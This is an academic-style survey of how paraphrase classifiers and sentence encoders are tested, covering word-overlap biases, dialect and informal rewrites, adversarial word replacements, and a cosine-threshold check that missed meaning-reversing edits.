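Atta-Duncan tested the equivalence itself by giving language models the same arithmetic problems in two notations and comparing their accuracy, using 1,000 problems for each kind of change. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost, with a minus sign for a gain.

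| Change | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral Small 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12" to "twelve" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| "0.25" to "25%" | −0.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "0.5" to "1/2" | 7.2 | 6.1 | −0.2 | 9.3 |
| "2 m" to "200 cm" | −0.3 | −0.4 | 2.6 | 28.1 |
| "8230" to "8.23 × 10³" | 1.5 | 9.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Writing numbers as words made almost no difference to accuracy, though the test covered only whole numbers from 2 to 12 in one type of problem. Fractions and units had a larger effect. Mistral's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9% when the problem used smaller units, and 265 of its wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten, which suggests errors in unit conversion. Some of the accuracy lost on scientific notation may come from answers that reached the length limit.

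The scoring program could not parse answers written in the form "8.23 × 10³", so it marked many correct answers wrong. This would have made the failure look much larger, but Atta-Duncan converted such answers to a format the program accepted. The table uses the corrected scores.

Mistral scored only 0.2 points lower with percentages than with decimals, but 44 of its answers changed from right to wrong and 42 from wrong to right. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) includes 336 similar pairs, with edits such as "$5" to "5 dollars", but counts only changes from right to wrong. That count would include Mistral's 44 new errors but not its 42 corrections, so ordinary instability would look like a decline caused by the new notation.

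## Paraphrases with few shared words, including informal rewriting

PAWS changes a sentence's meaning while keeping its words, so a model that relies on word overlap accepts pairs it should reject. The reverse test uses paraphrases that share few words, which the same model wrongly rejects. *PARADE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) includes an extreme example, in which two definitions of machine code are "the lowest level of code made up of 0s and 1s" and "binary instructions used by the cpu". They share only the word "the", so their Jaccard similarity is 1/15 ≈ 0.07.

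Ordinary training data makes this mistake more likely. Non-paraphrases share fewer words than paraphrases do in MRPC and in a collection of tweets that link to the same web page, according to *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders* (2022).

A fair test also needs non-paraphrases that share a topic but few words, like the questions about fruit low in fat and fruit that contains the most fat. If the sentences were paired at random, a model could tell from the topics alone that they weren't paraphrases.

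### The Adversarial Paraphrasing Task

Nighojkar and Licato paid crowd workers to write such pairs. Workers received a sentence from MRPC or from a collection of translated Czech text and had to write another with the same meaning and as different a structure as possible. The researchers then used a RoBERTa-large model trained on four entailment datasets to check whether each sentence entailed the other. They measured how alike the sentences were with BLEURT, a similarity score built on BERT and tuned on human ratings, which usually gives values between −2.2 and 1.1.

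The payment in dollars was

reward = m / (1 + e^(5b))²

where m is 1 if the sentences entail each other and 0 if they don't, and b is the BLEURT score. Pairs with a score above 0.5 earned nothing. A score of 0 earned 25 cents and a score of −1 earned 99 cents. One worker turned "So, can we please get out of here?" into "So is it okay if we please go?", which scored −0.064 and was worth about 34 cents. Workers could check an attempt before submitting it, and every checked attempt went into the dataset. The failed attempts supply the non-paraphrases.

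Nighojkar and Licato also trained Google's T5, a text generator, to do the task. They fine-tuned it on the tweet collection and divided the training loss for each batch by the total reward its outputs would have earned, if that total was at least $1. T5 then had up to 50 attempts at each source sentence, in rounds of ten, and stopped after any round with a success.

| | People | T5 on MRPC sentences | T5 on tweets |
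|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentences | 1,631 | 4,072 | 4,328 |
| Attempts | 5,007 | 62,986 | 75,011 |
| Attempts with entailment both ways | 64.6% | 59.6% | 22.8% |
| Attempts that also passed the BLEURT limit | 53.1% | 6.1% | 8.6% |
| Source sentences with at least one pass | 75.5% | 56.2% | 84.8% |

People passed on about half of their attempts, while T5 passed on about one in 16 with MRPC sentences. T5 makes up for its lower pass rate by generating more attempts.

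To test a paraphrase model, Nighojkar and Licato trained RoBERTa-base on the tweets and ran it on 1,261 of the human-written pairs, of which 63% entail each other. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which allows for the uneven labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "paraphrase" and "not paraphrase" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of incorrect ones. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.

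| Training data | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets only | 0.218 | 0.743 |
| Tweets and 3,746 human-written pairs | 0.440 | 0.809 |
| Tweets and about 138,000 T5 pairs | 0.437 | 0.716 |
| All three | 0.525 | 0.816 |

Before the extra training, the model's F1 was below 0.78, the score for always answering "paraphrase". Training on a few thousand human-written pairs raised the MCC as much as training on 138,000 generated pairs did.

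The low starting score is only partly due to unusual wording. The same model had an MCC of just 0.358 on MRPC, so it was already a weak paraphrase detector.

The labels are a larger problem because they come from the entailment model, not from people. That model labeled "Fracture a leg!" a paraphrase of "Break a leg!" It also labeled a pair as non-paraphrases when one sentence had "Fort Lauderdale" and the other added "Florida", apparently because it had not learned where the city is. A paraphrase model trained on these labels may partly learn to imitate the entailment model, including its mistakes. Its score on the test pairs would rise whether it got better at recognizing paraphrases or at imitating the entailment model.

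BLEURT also measures shared wording only roughly. It gave −0.871 to "Treatment successful." and "The treatment was succesful.", which differ by two small words and a typo. One of T5's passing pairs, two reports of a baseball result, shares six of ten distinct words. Sentences in pairs with higher BLEURT scores were still more likely to entail each other, so a model that judges by similarity keeps some of its advantage on this test.

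### Technical definitions

The machine-code definitions come from online flashcards, which students write to prepare for exams. He et al. paired definitions of the same computer-science term and had 40 computer-science students label the pairs. The resulting dataset, PARADE, has 10,182 pairs covering 788 terms, and 46.9% of the pairs are paraphrases. Because both definitions in a pair describe the same term, even the non-paraphrases share a topic.

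Fine-tuned BERT had an F1 of 0.709 on PARADE and 0.877 on QQP. Always answering "paraphrase" would give about 0.64 on PARADE and 0.54 on QQP, so BERT beat that strategy by about 0.07 on PARADE and 0.34 on QQP.

Reliance on word overlap is only one possible reason for models' errors on PARADE. Matching the two definitions of machine code requires knowing that processors run on binary instructions, and people without training in the field also did poorly on the dataset. SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, raised accuracy from 72.9% to 74.1%. The gain is small, but it suggests that some of the errors come from missing knowledge.

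### Informal rewriting

Informal writing lowers overlap even when the content words stay the same. "It's cold" and "It is cold" mean the same thing, but a program that splits text at spaces finds only one shared word among four, an overlap of 0.25. Spelling can have a similar effect inside a language model. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of "building", which a tokeniser may keep whole, and "buildin'", which it may split into three pieces.

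DuQM, the Chinese question set, has 812 informal pairs of three kinds. For 213 pairs, Zhu and colleagues added or replaced a small function word or punctuation mark, as in "so why people dream". For 468 pairs, they replaced one character with a common typo. The other 131 are fuller rewrites from a log of frequently asked questions. To find these, they looked for pairs in which the two questions had very different lengths and kept the ones that annotators judged to be paraphrases. In one pair, the first question asks for the best restaurant nearby, and the second begins "heeelp!!!" and asks which restaurant is best "in my area".

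| Model | Simple particles | Complex rewrites | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 98.7% | 46.5% | 68.0% |
| ERNIE-base | 98.4% | 56.2% | 65.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 98.6% | 64.1% | 64.2% |
| MacBERT-base | 99.2% | 61.6% | 65.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.5% | 65.1% | 63.5% |
| MacBERT-large | 99.8% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

All 812 pairs are paraphrases, so a model that accepts any pair with high overlap would also get near-perfect scores on the simple particles. The complex rewrites are more informative, but they mix informality with ordinary rewording. If a model rejects the restaurant pair, the cause may be "heeelp!!!" or the change from "nearby" to "in my area".

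Misspellings are hard because one wrong character often turns a Chinese word into another word, and a model has to decide whether the writer meant the change. The names of Shanxi and Shaanxi provinces, for example, differ by one character in Chinese, but swapping them changes a question's meaning. The six models were right on 94.5% to 96.0% of DuQM's pairs with a changed place name, so they don't just ignore small changes. The larger models did better than BERT on complex rewrites but slightly worse on misspellings, possibly because they are more sensitive to any changed word, including one changed by accident.

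Much larger collections of formal and informal text exist. *Dear Sir or Madam, May I introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (2018) introduced the best known, with over 110,000 pairs drawn from the question site Yahoo Answers. Its purpose is to train programs that change a text's style. As a paraphrase test, it has the same flaw as DuQM's informal pairs, because the two texts in every pair should mean the same thing.

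Formal and informal versions of a sentence don't always mean the same thing. Babakov et al. (2023), in *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing*, started with formal and informal versions of dialogue lines that people had scored for similarity of meaning. Some pairs scored low, and the researchers had to rewrite them by hand to restore the meaning.

### Dialect

In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) rewrote QQP in African American English. They wrote 11 grammatical rules, one of which turns "We are better than before" into "We better than before", and added a dictionary of 1,988 word pairs. A RoBERTa model trained on the original QQP scored 90.9% on unmodified questions, 89.8% after the grammatical changes and 89.5% after all the changes.

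The loss is small, perhaps because the program replaced words throughout the dataset. A word shared by both questions often changed in both, which would have preserved much of the overlap.

Speakers of the dialect checked the rules and, by majority vote of three, accepted 91% to 98% of the changes, depending on the rule. They judged whether the sentences followed the dialect's grammar, not whether the meaning had survived. Ziems and colleagues then built a smaller QQP test set in which speakers could approve the program's version or write their own. They wrote their own for 2,696 of 5,628 items, so a rule can evidently produce a grammatical sentence that speakers would still put differently. RoBERTa scored 89.2% on this set.

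Some dialect features affect the negation tests. "He don't have no camera" means he doesn't have one, so the two negatives do not cancel as they do in "not bad". On an entailment dataset, introducing such double negatives made RoBERTa wrong on 6.9% of the pairs it had got right, compared with 2.9% for changes to verb endings.

Newer tests mostly use sentence encoders. Yang measured cosine similarity with EmbeddingGemma, a small Google encoder from 2025. Standard English passages scored above 0.98 against rule-generated versions in five dialects. Tweets in African American English scored 0.92 against standard English versions written by people, slightly lower than tweets scored against copies with randomly inserted letters (0.951). Unrelated texts scored 0.41.

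Yang concludes that the encoder recognises the dialect versions as equivalent in meaning. The comparison can't establish this, because it includes no edits that keep the wording but reverse the meaning. An encoder whose scores depended mostly on shared words would also give high scores to rule-made versions, which change few words, and lower scores to freer human rewrites.

The evidence from other tasks is mixed. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) found that encoders built on large language models coped better than other encoders with dialect and social-media typos in edited claims. *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that dialect rewrites made AI agents worse at handling email, though it deliberately tested a worst case by applying every dialect feature as often as possible. Slang may be harder for models than dialect grammar. The model in *KurdSTS* (2025), a set of 10,000 Kurdish sentence pairs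 rated for similarity, had trouble with slang and shorthand.

### Why these labels are harder to defend

Almost everyone would agree that a question about fruit high in fat differs in meaning from one about fruit low in fat. Informal rewrites are harder to judge, because a change of register can also change the tone, the emphasis or what the speaker implies. *Annotation guidelines for the Turku Paraphrase Corpus* (Kanerva, Ginter and colleagues, 2021), written for a large collection of Finnish paraphrases, adds a separate "style" flag for pairs that have the same meaning but would not suit the same situations. The guidelines give that flag to all four of these pairs, shown in shortened translation. The last column applies the strict definition.

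| First sentence | Second sentence | What changes | Strict paraphrase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He assaulted four police officers. | He assaulted four coppers. | register | yes |
| Will you marry me? | Will you give me the honour of becoming my wife? | politeness | yes |
| He is old. | He is extremely old. | strength | no |
| My package will arrive today. | My package will probably arrive today. | certainty | no |

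Someone who is extremely old is old, but the reverse doesn't follow. A test that labels all four pairs "paraphrase" would therefore penalise a strict model for two defensible answers. The guidelines' rule of thumb for the flag is to ask whether a machine given one sentence should be allowed to produce the other. The answer depends on the machine's purpose. For example, a search engine can ignore some differences that matter when translating film dialogue.

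Trained annotators find these distinctions hard as well. Kanerva, Ginter and colleagues report in *Finnish Paraphrase Corpus* (2021) that individual annotators matched the group's agreed label 68.7% of the time in the first release of the Finnish collection. Ignoring the flags for style and minor deviations raised the figure to 72.9%. A BERT-type model trained on the collection found only 29% of the pairs with a style flag, though it had few examples to learn from.

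Dialect adds the risk that annotators misread a sentence. In African American English, "He been ate" means that he ate a long time ago. An annotator who doesn't know this use of "been" could easily accept "He just ate" as a paraphrase. Misspellings are the informal edits easiest to defend as preserving meaning, and the Finnish guidelines tell annotators to ignore them unless they make the meaning ambiguous.

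### Replacing shared words together

The tests so far change how many words two sentences share. *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification* (Shi and Huang, 2019) replaces words in both sentences at once. QQP labels these two questions as duplicates: "What is ultimate purpose of life?" and "What is the purpose of life, if not money?" Shi and Huang changed "purpose" to "measure" and "life" to "value" in both. BERT classified the original pair as a paraphrase with 99.4% confidence and the new pair as a non-paraphrase with 85.2% confidence.

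A search program finds these replacements. For a paraphrase pair, it may replace only content words that both sentences share. For non-paraphrases, it joins sentences from two unrelated pairs and may replace a noun in each with the same new noun, or do likewise with verbs or adjectives. The candidates are the words w with the highest value of

P(w | rest of first sentence) × P(w | rest of second sentence)

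where a BERT language model supplies both probabilities, so the new word has to fit both sentences. The program first blanks out each possible pair of positions and keeps the 25 choices that most reduce the target model's score for the correct label. It then tries the 25 best candidate words in those positions and again keeps the 25 most damaging results. It repeats this until the model gives a wrong answer or five rounds have passed. For the longer sentences in MRPC, all these limits are doubled.

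Shi and Huang ran the search on 1,000 pairs from each dataset, half of them paraphrases. BiMPM, one of the three models they tested, processes words in sequence and compares the two sentences at each step.

| Dataset and model | Before, all pairs | After, paraphrases | After, non-paraphrases | After, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP, BiMPM | 93.7% | 14.4% | 7.8% | 11.1% |
| QQP, DIIN | 94.6% | 31.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% |
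| QQP, BERT | 94.3% | 33.4% | 14.8% | 24.1% |
| MRPC, BiMPM | 92.3% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| MRPC, DIIN | 95.2% | 48.2% | 0.4% | 24.3% |
| MRPC, BERT | 97.0% | 45.6% | 2.0% | 23.8% |

These accuracies describe a worst case. The program tries many replacements and succeeds if just one causes an error, so the scores reflect how easily it can find a failure near an ordinary pair, not how often users would see one. Adding modified pairs to BERT's training data raised its accuracy on such pairs to 66.0% for QQP and 87.0% for MRPC.

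Some of the failures may also be labelling errors. For each dataset, Shi and Huang showed crowd workers 100 modified pairs that BERT had misclassified. On QQP, the workers agreed with the assumed label for 88% of the non-paraphrases but only 70% of the paraphrases. If 30% of BERT's errors on modified QQP paraphrases are labelling errors, BERT still misclassified about 47% of the modified paraphrases, compared with 11% before the changes.

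One modified pair suggests how the labels go wrong. QQP labels a question about losing weight at age 55 and one about losing weight fast as duplicates. The program changed "lose weight" to "buy anything" in both, producing "How can I buy anything at age 55?" and "What are some ways to buy anything fast?" The phrases "at age 55" and "fast" hardly mattered when the topic was weight loss, but they make up most of the content of the new questions.

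Word overlap alone cannot explain the failures on paraphrases. The two questions about the purpose of life share five of ten distinct words, and so do the two about the measure of value. A model that only counted shared words would give both pairs the same answer, so BERT's different answers must also depend on which words the questions share. BERT may have learned from QQP that questions about the purpose of life tend to be duplicates, without learning a general rule that applies to the measure of value.

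The failures on non-paraphrases look more like the overlap shortcut, but they occur at much lower overlap than in PAWS. In one example, the program put "credit score" into two questions, one about recovering a Gmail account and the other about the best school management software. BERT then classified them as paraphrases, although they share only two of 13 distinct words, an overlap of 0.15. Quora's example of a duplicate, about the most populous state, has an overlap of 0.31. A simple threshold low enough to accept the credit-score pair would accept many unrelated questions, so BERT probably gives far more weight to a shared topic word than to the rest of the sentence.

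## Testing similarity scores from sentence encoders

A website that merges duplicate questions has to find the closest match to a new question among thousands of stored ones. Sentence encoders suit this job because they give every pair a similarity score. Unlike yes-or-no answers, these scores can put the candidates in the wrong order, or put them in the right order but be used with the wrong decision threshold.

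### Cosine similarity and AUROC

The cosine similarity of two sentence vectors u and v, written cos(u, v), uses the formula given earlier for word counts, with the entries of the vectors in place of the counts. These entries can be negative, so the score can be anywhere from −1 to 1. The formula does not determine what a score of 0.8 means. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (Blagec, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that 11 sentence pairs rated by experts as nearly equivalent had an average cosine of 0.57 with one encoder and 0.97 with another, so a threshold that works for one encoder can be useless for another.

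AUROC measures how well the scores separate paraphrases from non-paraphrases without using a threshold. It compares every paraphrase pair with every non-paraphrase pair and counts how often the paraphrase pair scores higher:

AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (P × N)

Here P and N are the numbers of paraphrase and non-paraphrase pairs. Suppose three paraphrase pairs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two non-paraphrase pairs score 0.85 and 0.5. The paraphrase pair scores higher in four of the six comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.67. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, whatever share of the pairs are paraphrases. An AUROC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and an AUROC of 0 means that every non-paraphrase pair scores higher than every paraphrase pair.

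When the AUROC is below 1, every threshold misclassifies some pairs, just as with word overlap. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with two long sentences about research grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their cosine is 0.96, but it rises to 0.98 when one is negated. A threshold of 0.95 accepts both pairs, 0.97 accepts only the pair with the negation, and 0.99 accepts neither.

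### Simple cases that pair classifiers get wrong

Pair classifiers also output a score, so a website could use one to rank candidates. But they are trained only on whether each pair is a paraphrase, not on which of two candidates is closer. Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*, call this the pointwise approach. They tested BERT on the easiest candidate, an exact copy of the sentence, and also reversed the order of the sentences in each pair.

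| Data for training and testing | Label changes when order is reversed | Identical sentences rejected | Paraphrases scored above an identical pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 3.7% | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| QQP and the Quora part of PAWS | 4.0% | 0.5% | 21.3% |
| MRPC | 8.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Tweets | 7.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The 30.5% of QQP paraphrases that outscored the exact copy did so by an average of only about five points out of 100, and only 1.0% of non-paraphrases outscored the copy. This BERT model would therefore seldom rank a wrong question above an exact match, but its scores are a poor guide to which of several paraphrases is closest.

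Missing training examples seem to cause the errors on identical sentences. When Chen and colleagues added identical pairs to the QQP training data, BERT accepted every identical pair. Training on each pair in both orders only halved the number of labels that changed with sentence order.

An encoder that uses cosine similarity can't change a pair's score when the sentences are swapped or rate a sentence as different from itself, because cos(u, v) equals cos(v, u) and the cosine of a vector with itself is 1. Even a bag-of-words model passes both tests, so testing an encoder's ranking requires candidates that are not copies.

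### One, two or three swaps

Peng, Weir and Weeds (2023), in *Testing Paraphrase Models on Recognising Sentence Pairs*, built a test in which the similarity score should fall with each swap of words. They took paraphrase pairs from PAWS and made three successive swaps in one sentence of each pair. Each swap exchanged two words or names of the same type, and the type changed each time. In one sentence, Bhagat Beni has "also" said that Guru Arjan Dev attained enlightenment "only" through the Holy Word. The first swap exchanges the two men, the second exchanges "also" and "only", and the third exchanges "enlightenment" and "Word", which produces "attained Word also through the Holy enlightenment".

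The four candidates in each group are the true paraphrase and the three swapped versions. R-precision is the share of the R highest-ranked candidates that are correct, where R is the number of correct candidates. Only one candidate is correct here, so average R-precision is the percentage of groups in which the true paraphrase ranks first. Random guessing would average 25%.

Peng and colleagues also report Spearman correlation, which compares the whole ranking with the intended one. The two measures can differ sharply. An encoder that always ranked the one-swap version first and the true paraphrase second, with the others in order, would score 0% on R-precision but 0.8 on Spearman correlation. R-precision is also easier to interpret, because it doesn't depend on each further swap taking the sentence further from its original meaning. Swapping "also" and "only", for example, may matter little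 once the two men have changed places.

The swapped versions have an advantage in word overlap because the test compares each one with the sentence it came from, which has all the same words. The true paraphrase shares 95% of its words with that sentence in the Quora groups and 83% in the Wikipedia groups. To see how much this mattered, Peng and colleagues translated the true paraphrases into German and back, which reduced the overlap to 60% for Quora and 76% for Wikipedia. They corrected the Quora translations by hand where the meaning had changed. The table shows R-precision before and after back-translation.

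| Model | Quora, before | Quora, after | Wikipedia, before | Wikipedia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (pair classifier) | 69.84% | 65.08% | 77.57% | 67.00% |
| RoBERTa (pair classifier) | 76.19% | 73.02% | 85.31% | 74.00% |
| SimCSE, BERT version (encoder) | 71.43% | 31.75% | 41.97% | 31.00% |
| SBERT v1 (encoder) | 74.60% | 28.57% | 35.60% | 26.00% |
| SBERT v2 (encoder) | 66.67% | 4.76% | 28.44% | 15.00% |

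The Quora set has only 63 groups, and SBERT v2 got 42 of them right before the perturbation and 3 after. The perturbation left the wrong candidates unchanged and preserved the meaning of the correct one. An encoder that ranked by overlap alone would score 0%, and SBERT v2 came close to that even though its developers had trained it specifically on paraphrases.

The pair classifiers lost much less. But Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned them on QQP and PAWS, and PAWS contains many swapped pairs. Peng and colleagues used the encoders as published. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the classifiers did better because they process both sentences together or because they had been trained on similar edits.

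The classifiers had trouble with small differences too. Peng and colleagues had GPT-2 extend one sentence of a paraphrase pair, for example by adding that a man born in New York "was raised in Baltimore." BERT and RoBERTa labeled nearly all the original pairs as paraphrases, but also many of the pairs with five added words. Their accuracy improved substantially only after GPT-2 had added about 20 words. Some of these labels are defensible under the loose definition of paraphrase.

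Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, estimated the influence of overlap on ordinary, unedited pairs. They fitted the equation

score = α × meaning + β × syntax + γ × overlap + δ × word forms + error

to similarity scores from several models, including the cosine from SBERT. Human ratings supplied the values for meaning. All the variables were on a common scale, so a coefficient of 0.4 means that a rise of one standard deviation in that factor goes with a rise of 0.4 standard deviations in the score. On translated sentences, the coefficients for overlap ranged from 0.24 to 0.64 and those for meaning from 0.19 to 0.48. For the sentence encoders, the coefficient for syntax was around zero, which fits their trouble with swapped words.

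Newer encoders have the same bias toward word overlap. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a paraphrase of a sentence with another sentence that shared many of the original's words but had a different meaning. It found that word overlap caused errors throughout the layers of several models. Training a model specifically to produce sentence vectors reduced the bias but did not remove it.

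### Editing a graph of the meaning

Word swaps cover only one kind of change. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) instead edits a graph of the sentence's meaning. The graph has a node for each thing or event and a labelled link for each role. In the graph for "The snake bites the tiger", the biting event links to the snake as biter and the tiger as bitten. One program turns the sentence into a graph, a rule changes the graph, and another program writes a new sentence from it. Exchanging the two animals in the graph gives "The tiger bites the snake".

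The researchers altered sentences in one of five ways. They negated a node, swapped two nodes, deleted a node, replaced a word with its antonym, or replaced a word with a broader term ("snake" with "animal"). They kept only the new sentences that an entailment model classified as contradicting the original with more than 90% confidence. Two annotators checked 200 of these and agreed that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of cases, though they found the new sentence less fluent in 34% to 45%.

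The researchers measured triplet accuracy, which is how often an encoder rates the original sentence as more similar to its true paraphrase than to the edited sentence. Random guessing would score 50%. They used paraphrases from PAWS, which share 90% of their words with the original on average, and paraphrases written by ChatGPT, which share 40%. The table shows results for four of the 29 encoders.

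| Encoder | PAWS paraphrases | ChatGPT paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 95.5% | 82.0% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 91.3% | 70.5% |
| LaBSE | 97.3% | 55.3% |
| komninos (an average of word vectors) | 91.4% | 32.6% |

An encoder that averages word vectors ignores word order, yet it scored 91.4% with the PAWS paraphrases. This is probably because the generating program often rewords the rest of the sentence, so the edited version can share fewer words with the original than the PAWS paraphrase does. Choosing the candidate with more shared words then gives the right answer. The same encoder falls well below chance with the ChatGPT paraphrases, where word overlap favours the wrong answer. LaBSE, the best encoder on the PAWS set, ranks 20th on the ChatGPT set. A high triplet accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many words each candidate shares with the original.

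The ranking also differs from the one on MTEB, a popular collection of encoder tests. The correlation is 0.54, and the encoder that ranks first of these 29 on MTEB ranks 19th on Li and colleagues' test.

### The same edits across languages

In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) extended the method to more than 275 languages. They edited only English sentences, for which good graph programs exist, and compared them with existing translations of the originals. For example, an encoder has to place a Romansh translation of "The doctor believes the treatment works" closer to that sentence than to the version with "doesn't believe". Because the two English candidates are usually compared with a sentence in another language, word overlap does little to favor either.

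The next table compares error rates by edit type. The ALEE figures are averages over its 17 encoders on its 200-language set.

| Edit | Errors, Sentence Smith | Errors, ALEE |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 31.0% | 20.1% |
| Negation | 29.2% | 16.3% |
| Exchanged roles | 20.8% | 21.4% |
| Deleted detail | 10.3% | not tested |
| Broader term | 8.7% | 20.8% |

Negation is among the hardest edits in Sentence Smith but the easiest in ALEE. Word overlap may explain part of this difference. In English, a negated copy keeps nearly all the words of the original while a ChatGPT paraphrase changes most of them, so an encoder that relies on wording scores the negated copy as more similar to the original. The negated copy loses this advantage when the comparison is with a Romansh sentence. The two tests also use different encoders, which may contribute to the difference.

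The filters probably explain the change for broader terms. Replacing "snake" with "animal" normally gives a sentence that follows from the original, but Sentence Smith kept only contradictions, so the edits that passed its filter were unusually drastic. In a sentence about an auction house that sold a gun belt, one edit replaced "sold" with the supposed broader term "gave up". Another edit, classed as deleting a detail, removed the word "not". Michail and colleagues used a looser filter, which lets through subtler changes.

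In both tests, a person wrote the original sentence, but the edited one has passed through two programs that can introduce errors beyond the intended edit. On the 200-language set, the median length fell from 24 tokens to 20. In one example, a sentence about tidal forces and dark matter came back with a team "forcing the dark matter of the galaxy to darken". An encoder can reject such a sentence without detecting the edit. To measure this effect, the researchers could have passed sentences through both programs without editing the graph.

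ALEE also shows that encoders are less sensitive to a change in a longer text. When Michail and colleagues edited one sentence of a paragraph, triplet accuracy was about 15% lower than for single sentences. Larger encoders were not always more sensitive. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is built on a large language model, averaged 80.1% across the three sets, while the much smaller LaBSE averaged 87.9%. Accuracy also tended to be lower for languages with less text in a widely used training collection (a correlation of 0.77 on the 200-language set).

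### Matching the overlap

Frias examined tests that don't control for word overlap. People usually reverse an instruction by inserting or replacing a word, and restate it by choosing new words throughout. In his sentences, natural reversals had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements had about 0.06. A test built from such sentences confounds meaning with wording, because the non-paraphrases share more words with the original than the paraphrases do.

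To separate meaning from overlap, Frias gave each original sentence four partners, one for each combination of the two, as in the fruit questions described earlier. Each of the two tasks has ten originals, which makes 80 pairs in total. One task is to tell whether two hypotheses are the same, and the other is to tell whether a rewritten instruction keeps a constraint. Frias balanced the overlap before running any encoder, so the pairs could not be chosen to suit or defeat a particular one.

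Frias tested nine encoder configurations on both tasks, giving 18 cases. The table shows the range of AUROC for each comparison.

| What the encoder has to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Close from distant wording, with the meaning held equal | 0.975 to 1.000 |
| Distant restatements from close reversals | 0.000 to 0.040 |
| Same from opposite meaning, with overlap matched | 0.440 to 0.815 |

The middle row shows the unmatched test. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 cases, meaning that in those cases every reversal scored above every faithful restatement. A researcher who saw only this result would conclude that the encoders rank the pairs in the wrong order. The full set compares close pairs with close pairs and distant pairs with distant pairs, and on it the same encoders ranged from slightly below chance to moderately good.

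The two strongest encoders did even better on the most direct comparison, between complete reversals and paraphrases that both shared about 72% of their words with the original. Their AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.90 across the two tasks. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten pairs of each kind, and even the 0.90 has a 95% interval of 0.73 to 1.00.

Frias had made the same mistake. In all 180 of his first comparisons, reversing a sentence moved its vector less than restating it did, and he treated this as a main result. But only the reversals had kept the original wording. When word overlap was matched, reversals moved the vector more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

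The study is small. One language model generated the 80 pairs as short software and clinical instructions, and one annotator labelled them. The nine configurations are not independent because they use only seven different encoders. The drop to zero on the unmatched test is too consistent to be chance (p ≈ 0.002 for each perfect inversion, allowing for the shared originals), but the exact values on the matched test could change with other sentences.

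### A check that approved everything

Frias also tested a working safety check, which compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine falls below 0.60. It caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning; the lowest cosine among them was 0.832. In one instruction about patients with chest tightness, "Withhold the study drug" became "Administer the study drug", and the pair scored 0.961.

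The check also raised no alarm on 15 faithful rewrites, which scored between 0.869 and 0.993. It therefore never fired, although Frias describes such a check as firing backwards. A badly placed threshold would produce the same result even with a good encoder, but moving the threshold hardly helped. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels, stayed at or below 0.58 even when Frias chose the threshold using the test data, compared with 0.5 for a check that approves everything. This system's encoder was also near chance on the matched test, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.440.

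Better encoders still need different thresholds for closely worded and distantly worded pairs. The best thresholds for the two groups differed by a median of 0.26, but a single threshold has to serve both. Frias tested all nine configurations on both tasks, using five thresholds found in published software or recommended by a vendor. The median balanced accuracy was 0.525 and the highest was 0.700.

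Overlap causes much of the trouble, so Frias used his matched pairs to fit a rule that combines overlap with the cosine. Its balanced accuracy was 0.750 on one set of instructions but 0.533 on another set from a separate writing session. Overlaps for the faithful rewrites ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and from 0.06 to 0.79 in the second. The relation between wording and meaning depends on who wrote the sentences, so a correction fitted to one writer's habits can fail on another's.

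### Can encoders represent negation?

An older finding suggests that similarity scores from sentence encoders can't separate meaning from surface form. Blagec and colleagues trained six encoders on 1.7 million biomedical articles. They then negated 13 sentences and replaced a word with its antonym in seven others. They compared the cosine similarities between the original and altered sentences with those of 11 nearly equivalent pairs.

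| Encoder | Nearly equivalent | Negation | Antonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent2vec | 0.706 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| Skip-thoughts | 0.899 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Paragraph Vector, PV-DM version | 0.652 | 0.930 | 0.968 |
| Paragraph Vector, PV-DBOW version | 0.568 | 0.936 | 0.960 |
| fastText, CBOW version | 0.938 | 0.945 | 0.976 |
| fastText, skip-gram version | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.989 |

All six encoders gave the reversals higher average scores than the near-equivalents. But this is the kind of unmatched test that Frias warns about. In one negation pair, a protein "was reported to interact" with another in one sentence and "to not interact" in the other, and the two sentences share seven of eight distinct words. A nearly equivalent pair about cervical cancer shares only six of 18. An encoder could represent negation and still give these results if the difference in wording affected its vectors more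 than negation did.

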